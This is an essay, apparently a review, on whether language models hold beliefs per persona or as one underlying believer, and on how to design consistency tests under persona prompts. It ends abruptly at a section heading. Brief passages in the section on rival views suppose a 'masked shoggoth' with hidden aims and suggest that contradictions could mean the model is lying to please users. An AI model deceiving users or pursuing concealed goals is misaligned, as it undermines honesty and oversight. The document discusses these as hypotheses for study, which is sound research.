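# Consistency within a persona and contradiction across personas in language models: the empirical tests

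## One inconsistent believer or many consistent ones

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contradict themselves. A model will answer yes when asked whether the Earth orbits the Sun, but no if it has been told to play Aristotle, who placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the cosmos. This contradiction isn't a concern, because the user requested the role-play. But models also give incompatible answers when a question is reworded slightly or repeated in a new conversation, even though the user hasn't asked for any role-play.

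Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a model's contradictions show. The model may have no beliefs, since changing an answer from yes to no without learning anything new is poor evidence of belief. Or it may have more than one set of beliefs. On the *many-believers view*, the contradictions come from different characters or different conversations, each with its own fairly coherent beliefs, and appear only when their answers are compared. Its main competitor, the *single-believer view*, holds that one set of beliefs lies beneath all the characters, which the model merely acts. Experiments can test part of this disagreement. A researcher can hold a character fixed, ask it logically linked questions, and check whether its answers agree with one another better than answers given across characters or with no character at all.

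### How a model comes to answer as Aristotle

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which some of the probability goes to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark". The program picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. This picking, called *sampling*, usually involves chance, so a model can give two different answers to the same question even when it is playing the same character.

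The *context* is all the input the model has when it answers, including instructions, earlier questions and its own earlier replies. A *fresh context* carries nothing over from earlier questions. The model itself, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, stays the same between contexts.

In the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in books, articles, forum threads and other text. The people who wrote this text had their own opinions, so a good prediction depends on who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a story about Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda and David each believe and how their beliefs differ.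 A *persona*, in the broad sense that suits most of the experiments, is any character, role or point of view from which a model answers. A *persona prompt* is text placed before the questions that tells the model which persona to take, such as "You are Aristotle".

In the second phase, developers train the predictor on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and they reinforce replies that are helpful, accurate and thoughtful. This produces a default persona, *the Assistant*, so a chat model with no persona prompt still answers as a persona.

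According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model, the second phase of training keeps the basic arrangement. The model has already learned to simulate many characters, and the later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. People who use Claude mainly interact with the Assistant, which relates to the underlying model roughly as a character relates to the author of a story. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the underlying model, but as sensible to attribute them to the Assistant as to Linda and David. They say the persona selection model is not a new idea, and they are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour it explains.

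In one case they cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant were living in the nineteenth century. The bird names had nothing to do with the number of states. So a character can bring a set of beliefs with it, though a single answer can't show how consistent those beliefs are with one another.

### Why contradiction counts against belief

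*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a system can represent the world in ways that are not beliefs. Somebody who daydreams about a flooded kitchen, for example, represents a flood without believing there is one. The paper therefore finds it too simple to argue that models have beliefs because they reliably answer that Paris is the capital of France, which shows that they know it, and knowing something means believing it.

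Most accounts of what makes an internal state a belief look at how the state connects with everything else. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) introduced early tests of whether a model's answers stay the same under paraphrase, and whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it while leaving unrelated beliefs unchanged. The philosophical position closest to these tests is *interpretationism*, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing them is the best explanation of that behaviour. Its inner workings have no direct bearing on the matter. *Representationalists* also require the right kind of internal state. For a system to believe that the Earth orbits the Sun, it must have an internal state that represents the Earth as orbiting the Sun and plays the right part in producing what the system does.

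Inconsistency is a problem for both interpretationist and representationalist accounts of belief. A person who believes that the Earth orbits the Sun should show it whether they are asked directly, asked in different words, or arguing with a sceptic. A model's answers can change with the wording and the setting, and then the interpretationist has no single set of beliefs that predicts them. The representationalist may find a suitable internal state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not the next. Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that models do represent the world, still call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to explaining models by beliefs and desires. The same worry applies to the characters a model plays. According to *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), contradictory beliefs would undermine the idea that models are coherent characters at all.

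People contradict themselves too, and we still think they have beliefs, so the argument needs an account of how much contradiction is too much. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the weaker notion of *quasi-beliefs*, which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. On his account, a core of consistency is enough. A model that wavers on one subject lacks quasi-beliefs about that subject but keeps the rest. This standard suits experiments on models' answers, which measure behaviour and usually aim to find how often and where contradictions occur. However, it leaves open which believer the consistent core belongs to.

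### More than one believer

The argument from inconsistency has a weakness: it treats "the model" as a single believer. Answers of yes and no to the same question show contradictory beliefs only if the same party gave both.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the point with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, others believe a different set, B, and a third group believes everything in both sets, even where they conflict. A model trained on this encyclopedia will produce articles that contradict each other, so its output as a whole will match no coherent set of beliefs. A single article can still be coherent, because each training article had one author and some of those authors were coherent. To study this effect, Andreas generated 10,000 short artificial documents on the same pattern and trained a small network on them.

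Like the third group of authors, some of the people whose writing goes into real training data are muddled, and a model that imitates a muddled person well will contradict itself in character. On the many-believers view, then, a persona should be roughly as coherent as the character would be. Most human characters are fairly coherent, but not perfectly so.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer a similar reply without the encyclopedia. Suppose a user asks a model for poetry one day and starts a new conversation to play chess the next. They suggest that there are in effect two agents. The chess player has no interest in poetry but wants to win, and attributing that goal to it explains its moves well. Beliefs and desires may change from session to session and still explain the model's behavior within each one.

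It makes a large difference to the experiments whether the believer is the persona or the conversation.

If the believer is the persona, then the Aristotle that a model plays on Monday is the same believer as the Aristotle it plays on Tuesday, and its beliefs should stay coherent across fresh contexts as long as the persona stays the same. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) develop a position of this kind, the "model-persona view", in which the candidate mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that drive its behaviour whenever a given persona is active, in however many conversations at once. They count the view among the three strongest candidates but do not commit to it. Its attraction is that a persona, if it is stable and recurs, can have a coherent set of beliefs, while a whole model behaves too differently across settings for one set to fit.

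The persona view faces a smaller version of the problem of contradictory beliefs. Some users report that long conversations with a chatbot have drawn out a new and apparently conscious entity, which Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two people talking to Aura separately, who credibly tell it incompatible things about an event that happened after its training ended. The same persona now believes a claim in one conversation and the opposite in the other. They think the view is compatible with this, because different experiences explain the different beliefs, much as they do for one person at two times. In an experiment, then, the persona view predicts agreement between fresh contexts only where those contexts supply the same information.

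Another view is that the believer is the single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin attribute a view of this sort to Goldstein and Lederman, who in a 2025 manuscript look for entities whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model at work in one conversation passes that test, but the whole model does not. Goldstein and Lederman characterise its desires within a conversation as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, plus whatever goals the prompt adds. Chalmers holds a similar view, in which the believers are virtual entities that belong to the memory thread of a conversation. He thinks a thread can survive a switch from one model to another partway through. Beckmann and Butlin dispute that, but their disagreement doesn't affect a test that uses one model throughout.

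The conversation version claims coherence only within a single conversation. If Aristotle denies in a second conversation what he affirmed in the first, this version counts him as two agents, neither of which has contradicted itself. That makes it hard to refute. If a test puts every question in a fresh context, each answer comes from a new believer on this version, so disagreement among the answers is no evidence against it. If a test puts all the questions in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and repeat them, so agreement is weak evidence of coherence.

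On a stricter hybrid view, which Beckmann and Butlin call the "instance-persona view", a mind lasts only while one persona lasts within one conversation. A user who slowly talks the Assistant into becoming Aura would therefore have dealt with two minds in succession.

The number of believers also depends on what counts as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin reserve "persona" for stable profiles that a model returns to, such as the Assistant or the malicious character that appears after certain kinds of training. They think a model can play Charles Darwin without there being a Darwin persona. Aristotle would presumably also be a thin role that the Assistant plays. If they are right, there might be only a handful of believers, and the denial that the Earth moves would be part of the Assistant's role-play.

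### The rival views

That last thought is close to the single-believer view, on which the model believes the correct astronomy throughout and is only acting when it plays Aristotle. Goldstein and Levinstein offer this view as the other possible answer to the problem of instability. They suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, could explain the varying outputs, and that the variation would come from a gap between what the model believes and what it says. Contradictions would then be evidence of lying. The view has common sense on its side, because people ordinarily think about human actors this way.

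*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) describes two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Attributing beliefs and desires to the Queen predicts the game rather well, but Keeling and Street hold that she has no mind, because two players explain the game more simply and more robustly than two players and two characters do. They argue that characters in chatbot conversations, by contrast, may well have minds, located in the exchange between user and model rather than inside the model. But the standard they apply to the Queen also applies to a persona such as Aristotle. If one set of beliefs beneath all of a model's personas predicts its answers more simply than a separate set for each, then by that standard the personas don't have minds of their own.

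The persona selection model leaves this question open, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system, a neutral engine that runs the simulation, and anything that looks like pursuing a goal comes from the simulated characters. An intermediate possibility is that there is an actor, itself a humanlike persona, who plays the Assistant. The operating-system picture fits the many-believers view best.

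One experiment by Marks and colleagues gave a result one would not expect if each voice had its own separate outlook. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the *user* is about to toss a coin, and had the model continue the user's words. Heads would lead to a pleasant task about dice, and tails to a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its second phase of training, the same model typically put the odds near even across many variants of the set-up. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote for the user. Marks and colleagues do not think observations like this one are enough to decide between the pictures, and the experiment concerns preferences, which may not behave as beliefs do.

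Other writers deny that the character is a believer, whether or not there is one behind it. Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people should understand chatbots as playing roles, and urged caution about treating the models as if they were human. Beckmann and Butlin describe a natural reading of this approach, on which the model is deeply unlike an individual agent and its characters are too fleeting to be individuals. *Fictionalism about Personas* goes further and argues that personas are fictional characters which the model generates. It objects to realists, who think the model really has the persona's mental states, that nobody can explain how training would produce those states. Jonathan Birch argues on different grounds that the companion who seems to persist through a conversation is an illusion, because one step may run in a data centre in Vancouver and the next in Virginia,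 with only the written record to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates, and that a change of hardware need not break the connection between earlier and later mental states.

Experiments on coherence provide only limited evidence for or against fictionalism. Sherlock Holmes is fairly consistent from story to story because Conan Doyle kept him that way, but Holmes has no beliefs. A persona whose answers all fit together might be a believer or might be a well-written character. Coherence can still remove an objection, because a persona whose answers did not fit together would be a poor candidate for a believer on almost any theory.

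There may be no coherent believer at any level, whether model, persona or conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein report an argument by Raphaël Millière that current training produces shallow habits that are sensitive to the prompt, and they consider the possibility that a model's apparent goals are a patchwork with several competing sources. On this view, contradictions should appear within a persona as readily as between two personas.

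Contradictions also occur within a single persona and context. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning, but its reply called the sum incorrect, then called it correct, apologised for the confusion and concluded that it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to bad acting, like that of an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They guess that the model has learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that the model fails to combine the two. This may well be correct. But defenders of coherent personas can't explain every lapse as bad acting without making their view untestable, and lapses have to count against that view if they are frequent enough.

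### What the many-believers view predicts

The first prediction is that a model contradicts itself less often with a persona than without one. If contradictions come from a mixture of characters, fixing the character should remove many of them. The prediction is strongest for a model that has only been pretrained, because a bare question leaves open who is asking and who is answering. It is weaker for a chat model, which answers as the Assistant by default. A persona prompt then replaces one persona with another, and it is not obvious why Aristotle should be more coherent than a character developers have put so much effort into. The prompt might still help if the model tends to slip out of the Assistant character between questions and the prompt keeps it in the new persona more reliably.

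Second, the contradictions that remain should fall mainly between personas. On the patchwork picture, by contrast, a persona should disagree with itself about as often as it disagrees with others. The single-believer view leads to the same prediction as this one, because one actor who plays Aristotle and then Galileo will also produce clashes between the two roles and few within either. The instructions also guarantee some of these clashes. A model told to play Aristotle and then Galileo is expected to disagree about whether the Earth moves, so counting that disagreement as a discovery would overstate the evidence for the theory. Such comparisons need controls for disagreements built into the instructions and for chance disagreements from sampling.

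The third prediction concerns the unstated consequences of a persona's beliefs. If a persona believes the Earth stands still, it should say that the heavens turn when asked what causes day and night. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses follow-up questions of this type, whose answers should differ depending on whether the model believes its earlier claim or is merely stating it. Aristotle is a poor subject for such a test because his works and centuries of commentary on them are probably in the training data, so a model could give the right answer from memory. An invented character with an unfamiliar set of opinions would be better, because the model would have to work out the consequences.

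Finally, the persona should act on its beliefs and stand by them. Philosophers have long held that to believe something is, in part, to be disposed to do what would serve one's desires if it were true. An Aristotle persona asked to write a program that predicts the position of Mars should therefore put the Earth at the center. If a user objects, it should defend its astronomy or give it up for a reason that would persuade Aristotle, rather than turn back into the Assistant. Under the persona version, Aristotle should write the same sort of program in a fresh context, while under the conversation version he need only be consistent until the conversation ends. Someone who holds the single-believer view will look for the point where the act breaks down, most likely where the task needs a correct answer. An actor who never broke character would pass all four tests, and questioning could not distinguish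 that actor from a believer, so some researchers have also examined what the model represents internally while it plays the role.

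## What a fair test has to compare

A test of coherence, unlike a test of accuracy, doesn't require the researcher to know the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the number of stars in the Milky Way as an example. Nobody knows whether it is odd or even, but it can't be both. They make coherence one of four requirements for a belief-like state inside a model. They warn that coherence is too weak by itself, because a model that merely kept track of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

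Researchers can apply the same requirement to a persona's answers. But a count of contradictions alone is hard to interpret, because several coherent characters can produce the same count as a single inconsistent one.

### The four rates

Take a statement P, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun", and its negation, not-P. A researcher asks about P in one set of fresh contexts and about not-P in another, and allows only yes or no as an answer. Let *p* be the share of yes answers to P, and *n* the share of yes answers to not-P. Two yeses contradict each other, and so do two noes. If the researcher draws one answer at random from each set, the chance of a contradiction is:

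contradiction on a negated pair = *p* × *n* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *n*)

The *within-persona contradiction rate* is the contradiction rate when the same persona prompt precedes both questions. The *no-persona baseline* is the rate without a persona prompt. To calculate the *cross-persona contradiction rate*, the researcher takes *p* from one persona and *n* from another, then swaps the personas and averages the two results.

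An entailment works in one direction only. If the Earth orbits the Sun (P), then it moves (Q), so yes to P and no to Q is a contradiction. No to P and yes to Q is fine, because the Earth might move in some other way. If *q* is the share of yes answers to Q, then:

contradiction on an entailment = *p* × (1 − *q*)

The fourth rate, *repeat disagreement*, is the chance that the model answers the same question differently in two fresh contexts. For P it is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is zero if the answer never changes and reaches 50% if yes and no are equally common. In practice, researchers average each of the four rates over many questions.

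### Why personas must beat the baseline

Personas with different opinions will contradict each other more often than they contradict themselves, even if each holds its own opinions inconsistently. A lower contradiction rate within personas than across them therefore doesn't show that personas are coherent believers.

Suppose that a model without a persona prompt answers yes to "the Earth orbits the Sun" 98% of the time and to its negation 2% of the time, so it contradicts itself on about 4% of pairs. Playing Aristotle, the same model answers yes to the statement 20% of the time and to its negation 80% of the time, and playing Galileo it does the reverse. Each persona contradicts itself on 32% of pairs, about eight times the baseline. The cross-persona rate is 68%, so comparing only the rates within and across personas seems to favour coherent personas, even though the persona prompts have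 made the model less consistent.

When each persona's yes shares for P and not-P add up to 100%, the gap between the two rates is the square of the difference between the personas' yes shares for P. Here that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percentage points. The gap therefore measures only how far apart their opinions are.

The comparison with the baseline is more informative. Without a persona prompt, a model might answer questions about lying to spare a friend's feelings as a lenient character 70% of the time and as a strict character 30% of the time. The lenient character says yes to "such lies are acceptable" and no to its negation, and the strict one does the opposite, so each is coherent. But if the statement and its negation appear in separate fresh contexts, the answers contradict each other whenever the model answers as a different character in each. Lenient then strict gives two yeses, with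 a chance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. Strict then lenient gives two noes, also with a chance of 21%, for a total contradiction rate of 42%.

A second model might contain no characters, only one unstable set of beliefs. It answers yes to P 70% of the time and no to not-P 70% of the time. The chance of two yeses is again 0.7 × 0.3 and the chance of two noes 0.3 × 0.7, so the contradiction rate is again 42%. The two models look the same without a persona prompt, but holding one character fixed lowers the first model's rate to zero and leaves the second's at 42%.

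| Model | Contradictions, no persona | Contradictions, persona fixed | Repeat disagreement, persona fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coherent characters, drawn 70/30 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| One unsteady believer | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Says yes to everything | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A real persona prompt may select a character the model was already playing, but it may also introduce a third character with firmer opinions, or give a model with one unsteady set of beliefs a clear role. The contradiction rate would fall in all three cases, so although the many-believers view predicts a fall, finding one doesn't establish that view. A further check is to test statements on which the characters agree. If the lenient and the strict character both condemn theft, a model that only switches between them should hardly waver about theft, even without a persona prompt.

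The test also depends on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so a 70/30 mixture would give the majority answer every time and appear perfectly coherent. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026), which compared models' preferences across 110 forced choices, used a temperature of 1.0 to capture the full spread of answers and not just the most common one.

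### Wavering and systematic conflict

A persona can contradict itself because its answer to P changes from run to run, or because its steady answers to P and not-P don't fit together. Repeat disagreement measures the wavering. To isolate the systematic conflict, the researcher averages repeat disagreement over the two questions and subtracts it from the within-persona contradiction rate. The algebra comes out neatly:

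systematic conflict on a negated pair = (*p* + *n* − 1)²

This is zero whenever the two yes shares add up to 100%, as they do for the unsteady believer (70% and 30%). A persona that says yes to everything has a yes share of 100% on both. It has no repeat disagreement but contradicts itself on every negated pair, so all of its inconsistency is systematic.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to models that forecast events. The probabilities given to an event and to its opposite must add up to one, and if P implies Q, P must not get the higher probability. In a yes-or-no test, the share of yes answers replaces the probability. The second condition is useful because subtracting repeat disagreement doesn't work for entailments, where one of the two possible mismatches, no to P and yes to Q, is consistent. If *p* and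 *q* are the yes shares for P and Q, the better measure is *p* − *q* when it is positive, which is the smallest contradiction rate those shares allow.

Paleka and colleagues also allow for noise. An election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful, so they count forecasts for an event and its opposite as a failure only when the mismatch is at least about as bad as 50% for one and 60% for the other.

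Researchers should report the contradiction rate both before and after the subtraction. The rate before subtraction is needed to tell the two imaginary models apart, because they differ only in their wavering and both score zero afterward, with or without a persona. The rate after subtraction tests the simplest form of the many-believers view, in which a model is a mixture of coherent characters in fixed proportions. Such a mixture's yes shares on two opposite questions always add up to 100%, so any systematic conflict in the baseline counts against this form of the view. A defender can reply that the wording changes the proportions. For example, "Is it wrong to lie to a friend?" may bring out the strict character more often than "Is it all right?" does. In that case the conflict should disappear once the persona is fixed.

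Steady answers to a repeated question are weak evidence by themselves. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, put the same question to 30 of them 15 times each. For numerical questions, no answer differed from the majority answer by more than 10%, and for most respondents the answers didn't differ at all. A respondent that said yes to everything would be even more consistent. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Illusions of Confidence?* that evaluations of truthfulness rely too heavily on confidence measured at a single point.

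Rewording the question also fails to expose a model that says yes to everything. *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of logical reasoning about images, includes a model that answered yes to 98.6% of questions. Its answers to paired questions conflicted only 1.67% of the time, but its accuracy was 50.37%, about what guessing would achieve. A model that always says yes also passes every test of whether it accepts that P implies Q, because it never says no to Q. Only pairing a question with its negation exposes such a model, because it says yes to both.

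Biases of this kind are common. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several wordings, each in an independent request. Two wordings were "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" with a claim, which should get opposite answers. Llama-3.3-70B said yes to 38% of the first kind and 92% of the second. These shares add up to 130%, so it must have said yes to both wordings of at least 30% of the questions. The totals for three other models were between 120% and 128%, and only GPT-4o's was close to 100%.

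Braun instead concludes from the same counts that the models lean towards "no" in English, whatever "no" means. The conclusions differ because Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option when the question was neutral, but after "Do you disagree" a "no" corresponds to the first option. When the two questions are compared directly, four of the five models lean towards "yes".

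The order of the options can have a similar effect. When Babu and colleagues screened models for their study, Llama-3.1-8B reversed its choice 78% of the time when they swapped the two options. A fair test therefore varies the order as well as the wording.

### Answers the model can copy

A persona prompt such as "you believe the Earth stands still" already contains the answer to any question about whether the Earth moves. In an experiment by Babu and colleagues, ten models wrote descriptions of themselves, and other models read them and tried to make the same choices as the model described. For comparison, a model matched a fresh run of itself at 0.979, and unrelated models matched each other at about 0.89. The descriptions did not improve the match on average, but when the researchers listed the described model's actual answers in the prompt, the readers matched it at 0.955 to 0.960. A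 persona built from a list of opinions could therefore look almost perfectly stable when questioned about those opinions, because the model can copy the answers from its prompt.

One control is to leave what is being tested out of the persona prompt. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* built its simulated respondents from answers to one survey and tested them on another, after removing questions from the first that overlapped in meaning with the second. A stricter control is to ask only about what the prompt implies but doesn't state.

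Even then a model may match words instead of drawing inferences. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compared three language models with a much simpler method. Each received 20%, 50% or 80% of a real person's answers to a survey and had to predict the rest. The simple method turned every possible answer into a sentence and picked the one closest in meaning to an answer the person had already given. On a survey about automated cars, the language models always did better. On a survey about light electric vehicles, with only 20% of the answers known, they did no better than the simple method. Only the first survey's data are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Tests of personas need a similar baseline, because if word similarity alone predicts a persona's answers equally well, the agreement among those answers is poor evidence of belief.

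A model can also copy its earlier answers in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they intended to behave and then a task that measured the behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. Stated intentions about going along with other people's opinions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 in the same conversation and at −0.07, effectively zero, in separate ones. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Visible answers can therefore account for all of the apparent consistency on one subject and little of it on another, and researchers need to run both versions to tell which.

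Conversation history can also produce contradictions. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that a Llama model answered some questions differently depending on what came earlier in the conversation, and more often when the conversation kept to one topic. Using fresh contexts avoids both problems, but it can't test whether the individual conversation is what holds the beliefs.

A researcher can prevent the model from repeating its earlier answer in two ways. The first is to hold a conversation that never touches P, copy it, and ask about P in one copy and not-P in the other. Both copies then have the same history, and neither contains an answer to repeat. The second is to keep a single conversation and overwrite the model's earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced them with neutral text, repeated until it matched the original reply's word count, which removed the content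 of the replies but preserved the length of the history.

### Stereotypes

A model asked to play an environmental activist will probably give answers on coal, cars and flying that fit together. This would happen even if the persona had no beliefs, because many real activists hold that set of opinions and the training data contain their writing. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that stereotypes play a significant part in how consistent personas appear.

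*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) studies personas with *incongruous* opinions, meaning opinions that few people with the same background hold. One example is an activist who supports strong policy on emissions but opposes phasing out coal because the power grid might become unstable. Such a combination of views isn't illogical, but models often give the typical opinion instead, especially as a conversation grows longer. When Chu and colleagues gave three small open models a backstory based on a real survey respondent, the models picked that person's actual answers only 27% to 29% of the time. A special training method raised this to between 38% and 41%. These averages mix typical and incongruous people, so they don't show how much of the failure is due to stereotyping. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Large Language Model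 Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), separated the two groups and found models 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas.

The control is to test both typical and unusual personas and compare their contradiction rates. If the typical activist is consistent but the unusual one keeps reverting to the standard opinions, the consistency came from the stereotype. If the unusual one stays consistent, including on consequences its prompt never mentions, the model must be inferring something from the opinions it was given. Researchers will have to accept some refusals. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) deliberately kept neurotic, disagreeable accountants among its personas, and a model rejected that combination of traits as contradictory.

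### Logical skill

A persona may have a settled opinion and still give the wrong answer to "Is it false that the Earth does not move?", so a wrong answer is weak evidence of what it believes. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) argues that most consistency tests have this fault, because they use questions with one right answer and so confuse consistency with the ability to solve the problem. The paper instead uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. This makes it possible to examine whether the model keeps to its choice as the text continues, and to separate changes of belief from failures of reasoning and from bias.

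Larger models were not necessarily more consistent by this measure. Extra training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical errors. If that result holds for personas, the number of logical errors is a poor guide to how stable the underlying belief is.

For entailments, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* counts a pair as a test only if the model accepts both A and "A implies B". This excludes cases where the model misses the connection or the persona has its own reasons to reject it. A model may still accept both and fail to infer B, so it helps to include some pairs on which the persona has no opinion, such as whether a door that is not open is closed. Errors on these pairs give an estimate of how many contradictions come from lack of skill.

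The researcher should repeat these neutral pairs under every persona, because a persona prompt can itself make a model less capable. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role. In every model, the role lowered success at following explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A persona could therefore appear less coherent than the baseline merely because the model got worse at following the test's rules.

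Some errors are in the researcher's questions. A question meant to negate another may not do so, particularly if a program wrote it. Paleka and colleagues had a second model check each set of questions and reject any set that lacked the intended logical relation.

### Prompts that only add text

A persona prompt adds words before the question, and extra words of any kind can change the answer. After reading its self-description, the average model in Babu and colleagues' study matched its usual choices at 0.918 instead of 0.979. Unrelated prose of about the same length had only a modestly smaller effect. So a change in the contradiction rate under a persona prompt might have little to do with the persona.

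The remedy is a control prompt that works like a placebo in a drug trial. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) studies AI traders with assigned attitudes to risk. One condition repeats the trader's instructions at every step, and another inserts regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. The comparison indicated that the instructions worked through their content, not their position. *PsyAgent* (2026) used a control prompt almost exactly as long as the real one, with both averaging 514 tokens (words or parts of words), but filled it with another character's profile. The paper acknowledges that this profile may have introduced contradictory cues. Such cues would be a serious flaw in a test of coherence, so neutral prose is safer.

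Babu and colleagues also describe a control by Luz de Araujo and Roth, who compared 162 personas with 30 different wordings of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the rewordings did, so wording alone could not explain their effect. This control suits chat models because it keeps the default persona and changes only the phrasing. A fair test also needs to vary irrelevant details in the persona prompt, because *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they affect how well models perform, including larger models.

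### Fidelity and coherence

Studies of personas often report "consistency" without saying what the answers are consistent with. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) distinguished two kinds of contradiction. An agent makes a *consistency error* when it contradicts something it said earlier, for example by claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor. It makes a *persona consistency error* when it contradicts the description it was given. *Coherence* is the absence of the first kind of error, and *persona fidelity* is the absence of the second.

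A model can be coherent without being faithful to its persona, and the reverse is also possible. A model told to play Aristotle is coherent but unfaithful if it defends Galileo's astronomy from start to finish. If the persona is a man who has confused views about tax and contradicts himself whenever the subject comes up, the model is faithful only if it is incoherent.

Welleck and colleagues defined both errors but ran their experiments on persona consistency errors. They trained a program to detect replies that contradict the description and used it to rank those replies lower among the candidates. On statements about what the character owns or has, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the description fell from 32.5% to 9%. This large gain in fidelity does not show whether the replies agreed with one another. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement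 Learning* (2025) measures fidelity and agreement separately, by quizzing the speaker about its backstory and by checking each new line against the speaker's earlier lines.

The 2018 definition is also broader than logical contradiction. Welleck and colleagues count two statements as contradictory if the same person is unlikely to say both, such as one about looking forward to a basketball game and one about disliking sports events. By that standard, the activist who defends coal would be contradicting herself. Tests of the many-believers view need the logical standard, because under the broader one a model would score higher for following stereotypes.

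Fidelity is still useful in these tests because it shows whether the prompt worked. If a model told to play Aristotle keeps answering as the Assistant, a low contradiction rate reflects the Assistant's coherence, not Aristotle's. People who use models to simulate survey respondents also care whether the persona's answers vary as much as a human's. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) proposes that a persona should fail if its answers are more stable than people's. That makes sense for a simulation, but extra stability is no reason to deny that something has beliefs.

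### A design that covers these points

An experiment can combine these controls by varying three things independently.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Persona | No prompt; several wordings of "a helpful assistant"; unrelated text of the same length; a typical persona; an incongruous persona |
| Context | Separate fresh contexts; two copies of one shared conversation; one conversation with earlier answers visible |
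| Logical relation | The same question repeated; a rewording; a negation; an entailment |

Every combination uses the same statements, the same model version and the same temperature, set above zero. No persona prompt mentions the statements. Each persona also answers the neutral logic questions and a few questions that check whether the model stays in the persona. The researcher repeats each question often enough to estimate the share of yes answers, at least ten times, and swaps the order of the options in half of the runs.

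Refusals and evasive answers should be counted separately. If they counted as agreement, a persona could avoid every contradiction by declining to answer. *PICon* (2026), a system that interrogates personas over many turns, lowers the score of those that evade its questions. It also shows that checking answers in pairs can miss contradictions that appear only when several statements are combined, so some of the entailments should have two premises. *PICon* also questions real people, and none of its groups of personas matched their all-round consistency. Comparing personas with people in this way provides a realistic standard for judging a persona's contradiction rate.

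The many-believers view would gain support if contradictions in fresh contexts fell well below the baseline under both the typical and the incongruous persona, while the unrelated text and the reworded assistant prompts left the rate unchanged. If the rate fell only when earlier answers were visible, copying would be the better explanation. If it fell only for the typical persona, stereotype would explain it better. If contradictions were rare between copies of one conversation but common between fresh contexts under the same persona, the conversation would be a more plausible believer than the persona.

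## Reworded and negated questions under a persona

The first prediction of the many-believers view is that a persona prompt makes contradictions rarer. In the most direct early test, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave models statements from psychological questionnaires, reversed the meaning of the statements, and checked whether the answers reversed too. On average, the answers reversed less often with a persona prompt than without one, which is the opposite of the prediction.

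### Negation without a persona

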